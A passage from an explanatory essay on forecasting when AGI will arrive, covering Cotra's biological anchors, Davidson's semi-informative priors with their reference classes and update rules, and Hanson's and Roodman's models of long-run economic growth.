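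The formula also works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, and on a planet like Earth one has a 1 in 10 chance and the other a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance. Running the planet 10¹⁰ times as long would make the easier step nearly certain, but the harder one would still have only a 1 in a billion chance. The correction would be about 19 orders of magnitude, not 10. As Hanson's lock-picking example showed, we can't tell from the dates of the steps whether one was much harder than the rest.

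Even large corrections to the estimated computation required move the date less than you might expect, as long as available computation keeps growing exponentially. At 3.6-fold growth a year, requiring six more orders of magnitude adds 11 years, and requiring twenty more adds 36.

### A ceiling needs a different prior

Cotra's distribution for the evolution anchor has its median at 10⁴¹ operations, which makes sense if engineers will search about as efficiently as evolution did. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that 10⁴¹ operations would probably be enough and that the true requirement could be anywhere below that. A forecaster who makes this claim needs a prior that puts most of its probability below 10⁴¹ and spreads it over a wide range.

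The priors in Davidson's framework have long tails. However much computation developers use, AGI might need far more, and each failure makes it look further away. Davidson counts percentage increases in computation as trials, because it is so unclear which order of magnitude AGI will require. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI has arrived after *n* further orders of magnitude is roughly

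$$\frac{n}{c+n}$$

where *c* is the number of orders of magnitude it takes to reach a 50% probability.

Suppose that serious attempts begin at 10²⁰ operations, and evolution makes you 90% confident that 10⁴⁰ is enough. To reach 90% after 20 orders of magnitude, *c* has to be about 2.2. The probability of AGI by 10²³ operations is then 3/5.2, or 57%, even though the evolutionary argument is no reason to expect AGI so early. This happens because a long-tailed curve flattens, so it can only reach 90% by 10⁴⁰ if it rises very steeply at the start.

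A log-uniform prior avoids this by giving every order of magnitude below the ceiling the same weight, in this case 4.5%:

| Operations reached | Probability of AGI, long-tailed prior | Probability of AGI, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 31% | 4.5% |
| 10²³ | 57% | 13.5% |
| 10³⁰ | 82% | 45% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 90% | 90% |

Failure also moves the two priors' forecasts in opposite directions. If developers reach 10³⁰ operations without building AGI, the chance of success in the next order of magnitude rises from 4.5% to about 8% under the log-uniform prior, because fewer orders of magnitude remain below the ceiling. Under the long-tailed prior, it falls from 31% to about 8%.

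With a log-uniform prior, the exact ceiling matters surprisingly little. Spreading 90% confidence evenly over the orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10²³ operations and a ceiling of 10⁴¹ gives 5% to each. Raising the ceiling to 10⁴⁷ for selection effects lowers this to just under 4%, and raising it to 10⁶¹ lowers it to about 2.4%. Whether 90% confidence in any such ceiling is reasonable matters more, given how little anyone knows about how much computation it would take to simulate a suitable world.

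### The dispute over biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that we don't know how brains use computation or how the first AGI will use it, and that combining two unknowns doesn't produce knowledge. Alexander's review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, illustrates the point with cars, which don't have leg muscles, and airplanes, which don't flap their wings. Since machines can do an animal's job in a different way, there is no reason to expect AI to need about as much computation as a brain, or as evolution. Alexander also imagines a Victorian scientist who tries to predict the first spaceship by extrapolating the size of ocean-going ships until they are as big as the moon.

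Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from new kinds of algorithms, and to arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. This is a strong objection to treating 10⁴¹ as an estimate of what AGI will need. It is a weaker objection to treating 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, since a better method than evolution's would only lower the requirement.

Karnofsky had already drawn a looser conclusion from Cotra's work that doesn't depend on any single anchor being right. If Cotra's growth rates held, developers would go within a century from being unable to run a brain-sized model to having enough computation to meet even quite conservative estimates of what is needed. A forecaster can accept this and still think AGI requires more than computation.

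Carl Shulman, Bostrom's coauthor on the 2012 paper, replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that the computation available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude over the field's history, while human labor had grown by only a few. He argued that computation therefore explained more of the progress and deserved the most attention in a forecast. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether old methods could catch up if they had enough computing power, and whether a 1960s-style chatbot of any size could match GPT-3.

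Chess offers a partial answer. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, reported in the same thread on tests comparing the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship with later programs and hardware. Modern algorithms would have cut the cost of the computation needed to win that championship about 50-fold, and modern hardware would have cut it more than 1,000-fold, which makes hardware look more important. But no realistic amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so algorithms look more important when the comparison is based on playing strength.

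Mark Xu suggested that the two results can be reconciled if each algorithm gains less from extra computation past some point, and new algorithms help mainly by raising that point. If researchers usually find a suitable algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists, computation is a good measure of progress. That supports Cotra's choice to measure computation, but it doesn't show that AGI needs 10³¹ or 10⁴¹ operations.

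### What happened to the forecast

Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander reports that by 2026 most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and dates as early as the middle of that range had less than a 10% chance in Cotra's original model.

The biggest error was in the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, roughly 30% a year, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a goal that nobody has reached. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the algorithms behind leading AI systems were improving by about 200% a year, or threefold. Physical computation was also growing 3.6-fold a year, so effective computation, which combines the two, grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra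 had expected it to grow 3.6-fold. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

These rates also give a rough idea of where training runs stand. Six years of 3.6-fold annual growth from GPT-3's 10²³ operations gives about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026. Counting better algorithms as well, the equivalent in 2020 terms is about 10²⁹. That is past the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, but two orders of magnitude below the lowest neural-network anchor and 12 below the evolution anchor. At the combined rate of 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the evolution anchor in less than 12 years, though few people expect such growth to last that long.

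The choice of anchors mattered much less than the growth rate. Alexander finds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so the model's dates barely change when he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days. He credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve smoothly as computation grew, and Yudkowsky with expecting AGI well before the 2050s, although the new kind of algorithm Yudkowsky had in mind hasn't appeared.

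*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, shows how later forecasters used Cotra's work. According to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, the scenario's coauthor Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates of the computation AGI would need. The essay considers estimating that amount the hard part of the problem, and evolution had provided only a very loose limit on it.

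## How do past technologies give a yearly probability of AGI?

A forecaster can also set aside how AGI would work and look at how long people have taken to reach comparable goals. In 2021, Davidson used such records to estimate the probability that someone builds AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. Davidson chose 2036 to compare the result with an estimate by Karnofsky, who in 2016 gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

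### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose you know nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. How likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising every day, and gave equal weight to every value of *p* between 0 and 1. This leads to the rule of succession:

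$$P(\text{next trial succeeds}) = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2}$$

It is as if you had seen one success and one failure before the first real trial.

To apply the rule to AGI, count each year since 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is

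$$1 - \frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = 1 - \frac{65}{81} \approx 20\%$$

Davidson argues that Laplace's rule gives too high a starting probability and ignores how difficult a project is. In 1956, before any trials, it would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, but the rule can't account for this because it would give the same probabilities for building a ladder to the moon. Davidson also argues that a prior that was far too high in 1956 will still be too high after 64 failures.

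The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the probability of AGI in the first ten years is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's forum post about the model, replied that the length stops mattering after a while. This is correct, since monthly trials also give 20% by 2036. Davidson agrees, but adds that the length stops mattering only once the rule implies that AGI would very likely exist already. So the main objection to the 20% figure is that the same rule gives too high a probability of AGI in the early years. The same commenter noted that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field were also "gloriously optimistic". Davidson accepts this as a reason to start with a somewhat higher probability, though not 50%.

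### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the trials but replaces Laplace's even spread over *p* with a beta distribution, which gives the formula 1/(γ + *n*/α) from the earlier discussion of repeated trials. The forecaster has to choose the first-trial probability (1/γ), the number of virtual successes (α), the regime start-time from which failures count (usually 1956), and what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule is the special case where γ is 2 and α is 1.

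With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials, after *n* failures, simplifies to

$$\frac{k}{\gamma + n + k - 1}$$

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the result is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. The same formula with *n* set to zero shows what the forecast for a 16-year period would have been without the failures:

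| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, no failures yet | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failure to build AGI so far is strong evidence against it only for someone who expected it early. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years learns almost nothing from the first 64 years without it. Davidson concludes that this failure can't by itself justify a forecast much below 5%. Anyone who gives a forecast that low on this kind of evidence must have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

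The model also avoids the problem with trial lengths, as long as the forecaster first fixes the probability for a whole period. If the forecaster assigns a 10% chance to AGI in the first twenty years, the first-trial probability is 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. Both then give a 5.3% chance in the first ten years.

The number of virtual successes matters much less. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. Davidson prefers values in this range because he finds that much lower ones make the estimate fall too far after failures, and much higher ones make it fall too little. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty trials fail, the estimate drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes but only to 1/105 with ten. Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the forecast, connected this choice to the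 reference class problem. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard, you could be confident in your first estimate and use many virtual successes. AGI is instead loosely linked to several classes that differ widely, which favors using few.

### Four reference classes

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, affects the result most. Davidson derives it from the chance of success over some decades. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, far too few technologies succeeded in their first year to estimate it by counting them. In an example with made-up numbers, researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within twenty years. Setting 20/(γ + 19) equal to 0.25 gives γ = 61, so the first-trial probability is 1/61.

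The class that Davidson trusts most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Such fields have sometimes moved very fast. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1945 there was an atomic bomb. In 1900 nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon. Davidson lists 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. They are all successes, and Davidson acknowledges the selection bias, so the list can't show how often fields fail. The numbers come from judgment about how far to discount it:

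- A 3% chance of AGI in the first century of effort, which Davidson thinks it would be hard to go below, means a first-trial probability of about 1/3000.
- A conservative estimate of 25% in the first century means 1/300.
- An optimistic estimate of 50% in the first fifty years means 1/50.

The highest of these estimates is 60 times the lowest. Davidson prefers a probability of at least 5% over the first fifty years, or about 1/1000 per year.

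The next reference class checks this reasoning. If being the goal of a research field gives AGI a decent probability, it should do the same for other transformative technologies that researchers are pursuing, and the total number expected to arrive should be plausible. Davidson supposes that there were ten such technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, which is less than 1 in 200 per technology per year. Davidson's bound on the first-trial probability is looser, at 1/100, but the two figures are consistent if each field has already failed about a hundred times, because 1/(100 + 100) is 1/200. Expecting only 0.25 arrivals tightens the first-trial bound to 1/300. Davidson considers this check very relevant in principle, but says it is hard to do cleanly and puts "very little stock" in the numbers.

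A third comparison is with inventions that transformed work and society. Davidson's two examples, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, fall within the last 10,000 years, a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year that would make AGI look very unlikely. But technology now improves much faster than it did for most of that time, so Davidson assumes that a year with 2% technological progress is twice as likely to bring a transformation as a year with 1%. This gives a chance of transformation in 1957 between 1/130 and 1/40, depending on how one measures the total progress in human history. AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so its chance should be lower. Davidson uses 1/130 as the upper bound in the full analysis and a rounder 1/100 in the summary.

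The industrial revolution is one of the two successes behind this bound, and without it the range would halve, to between 1/260 and 1/80. It also began the period of fast progress that lifts the rate so far above 1 in 5,000. Davidson allows that the number of cases with an impact comparable to AGI may be zero. With so few cases, we can infer little more from the class than that transformations are rare.

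Finally, AGI might depend on a deep insight, like the proof of a mathematical conjecture. The research project AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. These are the best data of the four, but Davidson finds them the least informative because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who also reviewed the forecast, took them more seriously because he thought the rate of other kinds of breakthroughs may well bear on AGI.

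| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of research fields | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies now being sought | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Inventions that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and doesn't combine them with a formula. Davidson prefers a yearly probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess, and thinks someone could reasonably differ from that guess by a factor of three or more in either direction. A factor of three already covers nearly the whole range. The reference classes mainly give some reason to reject extremes, such as 1 in 100,000 or Laplace's 1/2, and the choice within Davidson's range is up to the forecaster.

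### Counting research and computation instead of years

So far a year in which ten people work on AI counts for as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson also tries trials based on the amount of research, using a standard economic model of technological progress. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers and *R* the total researcher-years so far. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\varphi}$$

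where δ is a constant and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology kept improving at a roughly steady rate, which implies that φ is below 1. In that case the equation gives

$$A = kR^{m}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}$$

with *k* another constant. Each 1% increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, *m* is 2, and 1% more research brings about 2% more technology. Davidson then assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that every 1% increase in total research does too.

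Treating each researcher-year as a trial would be simpler, but it has odd results in an exponentially growing field. The model would have concentrated its probability of AGI around one particular time, decades after the field began. And if the field kept growing for a thousand years without success, the model would still give just as high a probability of AGI in the next year.

To keep the 1/300 from the reference classes, Davidson needs to know how fast a typical field grows. The number of American researchers grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he counts a 4.3% increase in total research as one trial. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, or roughly two and a half trials a year. That gives about 160 failed trials by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%.

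Fast growth also means more failures to learn from, so two and a half times as many trials only doubles the forecast. The forecast is sensitive to what counts as typical growth, and drops to about 5% if the benchmark is 8.6% a year, near the top of the range for individual fields.

Trials based on computation need a further conversion, from research to computation. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given image-recognition score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson infers that one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of computation, so one trial corresponds to a 23% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system.

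The count of trials starts from the computation a dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3. The fall in price and the rise in spending add up to nearly 18 orders of magnitude, or about 190 failed trials. Davidson expected the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, there would be 37 more trials and a 7% chance of AGI. If it cost $100 billion, there would be 69 more trials instead of 37, and a 12% chance.

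Davidson averages this approach with three that use biology:

- Under the lifetime anchor, there is a 50% chance of AGI by the time one system uses 10²⁴ operations, Davidson's estimate for a human brain's first thirty years.
- Under the evolution anchor, the 50% point is Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations, and AGI is impossible below 10²¹, the amount needed to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while developers fix its bugs.
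- A log-uniform prior spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹.

With equal weight on the low and high spending forecasts, these give about 12%, 18% and 22% by 2036. The evolution anchor gives a higher probability than the lifetime anchor, even though it requires 10¹⁷ times as much computation, because its trials begin at 10²¹ operations. Developers had only recently passed that level, so there are hardly any failed trials to count. The lifetime anchor implied about a 50% chance of AGI by 2020, so the fact that AGI had not arrived by then lowers its estimate much more. Averaging all four approaches gives Davidson's central estimate of 15% for trials based on computation, compared with 4% for trials based on years and 8% for trials based on research.

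### Combining the rules

Davidson uses several definitions of a trial. Each full set of inputs is an update rule, and the final forecast is a weighted average over several rules, plus some weight on AGI being impossible. Davidson adjusts the weights according to the probability of AGI by 2020 under each rule.

Leaving the weights fixed would be incoherent, as Davidson shows with the example of a button. Under one rule, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes a sound. Someone who gives the rules equal weight thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound. But if the weights stay equal after every silent press, each press seems to have a 25% chance of making a sound. Three presses then have a 58% chance of producing at least one sound, which contradicts the 50% chance that the button never makes one.

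The formulas above roughly reproduce Davidson's central forecast, which assumes that the largest training run in 2036 will cost $1 billion:

| Update rule | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Research | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computation, converted from research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Computation, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
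| Computation, evolution anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is a little over 7%. Davidson's own calculation gives 7.5%, rounded to 8%. Davidson set the initial weights by intuition.

The low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores computation, and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, puts most of its weight on research and computation, allows the largest training run to cost up to $100 billion, and mostly counts failures only from a recent date. Davidson considers both fairly extreme because several separate assumptions push each one in the same direction. For 2100, the low, central and high estimates are 5%, 20% and 35%. According to Epoch AI, the probability of AGI in the central forecast reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century.

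If you allow for the possibility that AGI can't be built, raising the first-trial probability beyond a certain point lowers today's forecast. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and put the other 80% on yearly trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance of impossibility to 29%, and AGI by 2036 has a probability of 6.3%. With 1/10, the chance of impossibility rises to 67% and the forecast falls to 5.9%. With Laplace's rule, the chance of impossibility rises above 90% and the forecast falls below 2%. Davidson uses this as another argument against first-trial probabilities much above 1/100, since 64 years of failure shouldn't convince anyone that AGI is impossible.

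### Which facts the model uses

Davidson lists the facts that the forecast takes into account and those it leaves for later:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| A serious field began in 1956 with the aim of building AGI | What AI systems have achieved, and the methods behind them |
| Science and technology have produced many major advances in recent centuries | Estimates of how far along the road to AGI we are |
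| Most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle | When AI researchers expect AGI |
| AGI is an ambitious goal and would have a massive effect on society | Estimates of the computation AGI requires |
| Past and projected numbers of years, researchers and operations | Comparisons between the design of AI systems and the brain |
| Nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020 | Physical limits and theorems from computer science |

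Davidson also allows some intuitions about what a sensible forecast looks like, such as that AGI shouldn't be ten times as likely to arrive in the 2050s as in the 2060s. But he excludes even the modest argument that AGI won't arrive before 2023 because current systems are still some way off.

Davidson doesn't always keep to this boundary. To show that AGI belongs among feasible technologies, he cites the expert consensus that it is possible, but also the view of many experts that it may be possible within a few decades, which is close to the kind of opinion in the right-hand column. He also uses a result from AI research to convert between research and computation, which he admits isn't "strictly allowed".

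The list of included facts contains neither human beings nor the existence of life. They affect the yearly model only indirectly, through the experts' belief that AGI is feasible, which is presumably based in good part on the example of the brain. Elsewhere, Davidson calls a human being an "existence proof" of general intelligence when discussing why AGI is less likely to be impossible than, say, the philosopher's stone. If someone who had never heard of thinking animals started with a 50% chance that AGI was impossible, instead of Davidson's 10%, the yearly model's forecast for 2036 would fall from 3.7% to 1.9%.

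The lifetime and evolution anchors use biology even more directly. They are also estimates of the computation AGI requires, which is on Davidson's list of exclusions. Davidson concedes that they depart "somewhat from the spirit" of the project, but keeps them because their results are broadly similar to those of the other method. However, moving their weight to the computation rule that doesn't use biology would lower the central forecast from over 7% to about 6%.

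### Objections to the model

AI research isn't a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 for that year means little if taken literally. Davidson accepts in his reply to Hájek and Strasser that the assumption is unrealistic. One response is to start the count later, after researchers have laid some groundwork. Another is to change the model so that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty.

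Davidson tests the second idea while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at about 25%. Success becomes much less likely in the early years and more likely in later decades. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. If researchers must complete the steps in order, the effect is similar but stronger. Davidson argues that most reasonable changes to the shape of the curve would alter the forecast by less than a factor of two, but says the argument isn't conclusive.

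In these models, the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, so researchers might have had just one left in 2020. Suppose we knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years. Even with Laplace's generous 20% for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%. Assuming a constant chance per trial is therefore fairly harmless for someone who has no idea how far AI has come, but it could be badly wrong for someone who does.

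Halpern thought changes over time deserved more attention than Davidson gave them. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster would have to recalculate the inputs after each one. A government hostile to AI research might also come to power, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Halpern also suspected ten clever people could think of relevant factors the model omits. Davidson agreed that the model probably leaves out such unknowns and that readers should treat it as one perspective among several.

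Halpern's main concern was the use of a single probability. You would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin you know nothing about, although you should be much more confident about the first. Averaging over update rules loses the same information, because you can't tell from the final 8% how far apart the rules' estimates were. Halpern would keep the separate probabilities, each with its own weight, and choose the action that minimizes the worst weighted regret.

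Davidson's reply gives an example of how this could change a decision. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. Four out of five equally weighted models imply that AGI is far. The expected payoff of investing is then 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximizes expected payoff won't invest. But if the fifth model is right, not investing yields 2 less than investing would, whereas investing can yield at most 1 less than not investing. Someone who wants to avoid the larger regret will therefore invest. Davidson said that comparing such rules would need a much more ambitious project, covering the available actions and their payoffs, and that he had started with the simplest version.

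Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by saying that, ideally, readers who trust the authors of a mathematical paper can learn its assumptions and conclusions from the introduction. In other papers, they have to search the whole text for key assumptions. Several assumptions in Davidson's model are easy to miss, such as the 4.3% benchmark for a typical field, and some of them affect the result as much as the choice of reference class does.

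The forum commenter who defended Laplace's rule also suspected Davidson of updating twice on the same failure. Perhaps we call AGI "highly ambitious", and so lower the first-trial probability, only because 65 years of work haven't produced it. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labor, though hindsight may still have influenced the preferred range.

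Another commenter raised a selection effect. If an early AGI would have killed everyone, nobody would be alive to observe a success, so we couldn't treat the absence of AGI so far as ordinary evidence. Whether this is right depends on whether one accepts the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption, but at most it would cancel the update from past failures. In the yearly model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, cancelling that update would raise the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.1%.

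## How far back should the history count?

Davidson's yearly model counts failures from 1956, when a research field first set out to build AGI. Other starting dates are defensible, and for a forecaster whose prior is fairly optimistic, the choice can change the forecast more than fiftyfold. Forecasters who extrapolate economic growth must also choose how far back to start, because the trend over the last 150 years gives a very different forecast from the trend over the last 10,000.

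### When failures start to count

Failures before the regime start-time, the date when the count begins, should say very little about the chance of success after it. Davidson compares five candidates:

- 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as a human brain has
- 1956, when AI research began
- 1945, the date of the first digital computer
- 1650, around when philosophers started trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols
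- 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate parts of their work, and AGI would automate all of it.

With yearly trials and one virtual success, these dates give the following probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| Failures count from | Starting from 1/50 | Starting from 1/100 | Starting from 1/300 | Starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
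| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

For a first-trial probability of 1/100, a start in 2000 means 20 failures by 2020, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/(100 + 20 + 15), or 12%. A start in 5000 BC means about 7,020 failures, and the chance is 16/(100 + 7,020 + 15), or 0.22%. That many failures outweigh the starting probability, so the bottom row barely changes from left to right. The last column is also nearly flat until the bottom row, because a few decades of failure barely lower a starting probability of 1/1000.

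The argument for starting in 2000 is that if AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, nobody could have built it in 1970, so the failure to build it then isn't evidence about attempts with better machines. The later start matters more when trials are counted in units of research or computation instead of years. With Davidson's high-end assumptions, it raises the probability of AGI by 2036 to 25% when trials are counted in research and 28% when they are counted in computation.

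### Weighting the early years

The 5000 BC row gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of producing AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson calls the resulting forecasts misleading because technology now improves much faster than it did in ancient times. He corrects for this by counting each early year as a fraction of a trial.

He tries three ways of setting the fraction. One uses world population, on the idea that twice as many people should make twice as much progress. Another uses the percentage growth of the world economy. The third uses the growth of income per person in France, which has long records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. In each case, an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial.

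| How early years count | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/100 | AGI by 2036, starting from 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | about 7,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| By economic growth | 220 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| By population | 168 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| By technological progress | 139 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Not at all | 0 | 8.9% | 4.2% |

An average early year now counts for only a thirtieth to a fiftieth of a modern one. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, this weighting raises the forecast back to between 4% and 5%. It stays below the earlier 8.9% because a couple of hundred extra failures still count. Even Laplace's starting probability of 1/2 gives no more than about 7%.

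Forecasters discount the early years mostly because they know about the industrial revolution. Someone who knew only that 7,000 years had passed without AGI would have no reason to discount any of them. The weights come from the record of population and growth, which is so lopsided largely because of what happened after about 1800. The forecaster uses the industrial revolution as background knowledge to help decide what counts as a trial, not as a success or a sign that AGI is close.

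The weights measure general progress, though, not progress toward thinking machines, so better plows in medieval France count as partial attempts at AGI. A forecaster who finds that strange can start the history in 1956.

Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Even if people have implicitly been trying to build AGI since civilization began, a large share of all the research and computation ever devoted to it will occur in the coming decades. The starting date therefore matters less than it would if we counted only years.

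### Growth eras

Economic history can also be a reference class. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. If past growth gave strong reasons to expect about 3% a year until 2100, it would rule out transformative AI in this sense over that period, even without evidence about computers.

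Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, divided the past two million years into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. His preferred model allows one era to blend gradually into the next:

| Era | Time for world output to double | Speed compared with the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times faster |
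| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times faster |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 145 to 250 times faster |

(Hunting is compared with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared.) If an era that fast became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

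Hanson's method is much less informative about when the next era would start. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Comparing it with the era of brain growth gives 2072, and a different way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120. In a simpler model, which adds the eras together instead of blending them, the next era's doubling time could be as long as four years.

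Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred one predicted 22-fold. The preferred model has since overestimated growth. Its fitted values imply that output should have doubled about every 13 years in the 2000s and 2010s, but according to Open Philanthropy, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. In a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster era within a century.

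### Roodman's model of world output

Growth might instead have sped up continuously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tested this idea for Open Philanthropy with data going back to 10,000 BC. Leaving out randomness and a small term for depreciation, his model says that the growth rate *g* depends on the size of the economy *y*:

$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

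Here *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the economy grows at the same percentage rate forever. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, which makes it bigger still. Roodman's estimate of *B* is 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Solving the equation gives

$$g = \frac{1}{B\,(t_c - t)}$$

where *t* is the current date and *t*<sub>c</sub> is the date at which output becomes infinite. Each time the remaining years halve, the growth rate doubles.

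Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues or early inventions, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. Actual world output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Projected from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Projected growth first passes 30% a year in about 2043.

He doesn't expect infinite output. Real growth happens in finite steps, people would change how much they consume and invest, and the energy reaching us from the sun and the Earth's interior limits what we can produce. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in a related model, the approaching explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

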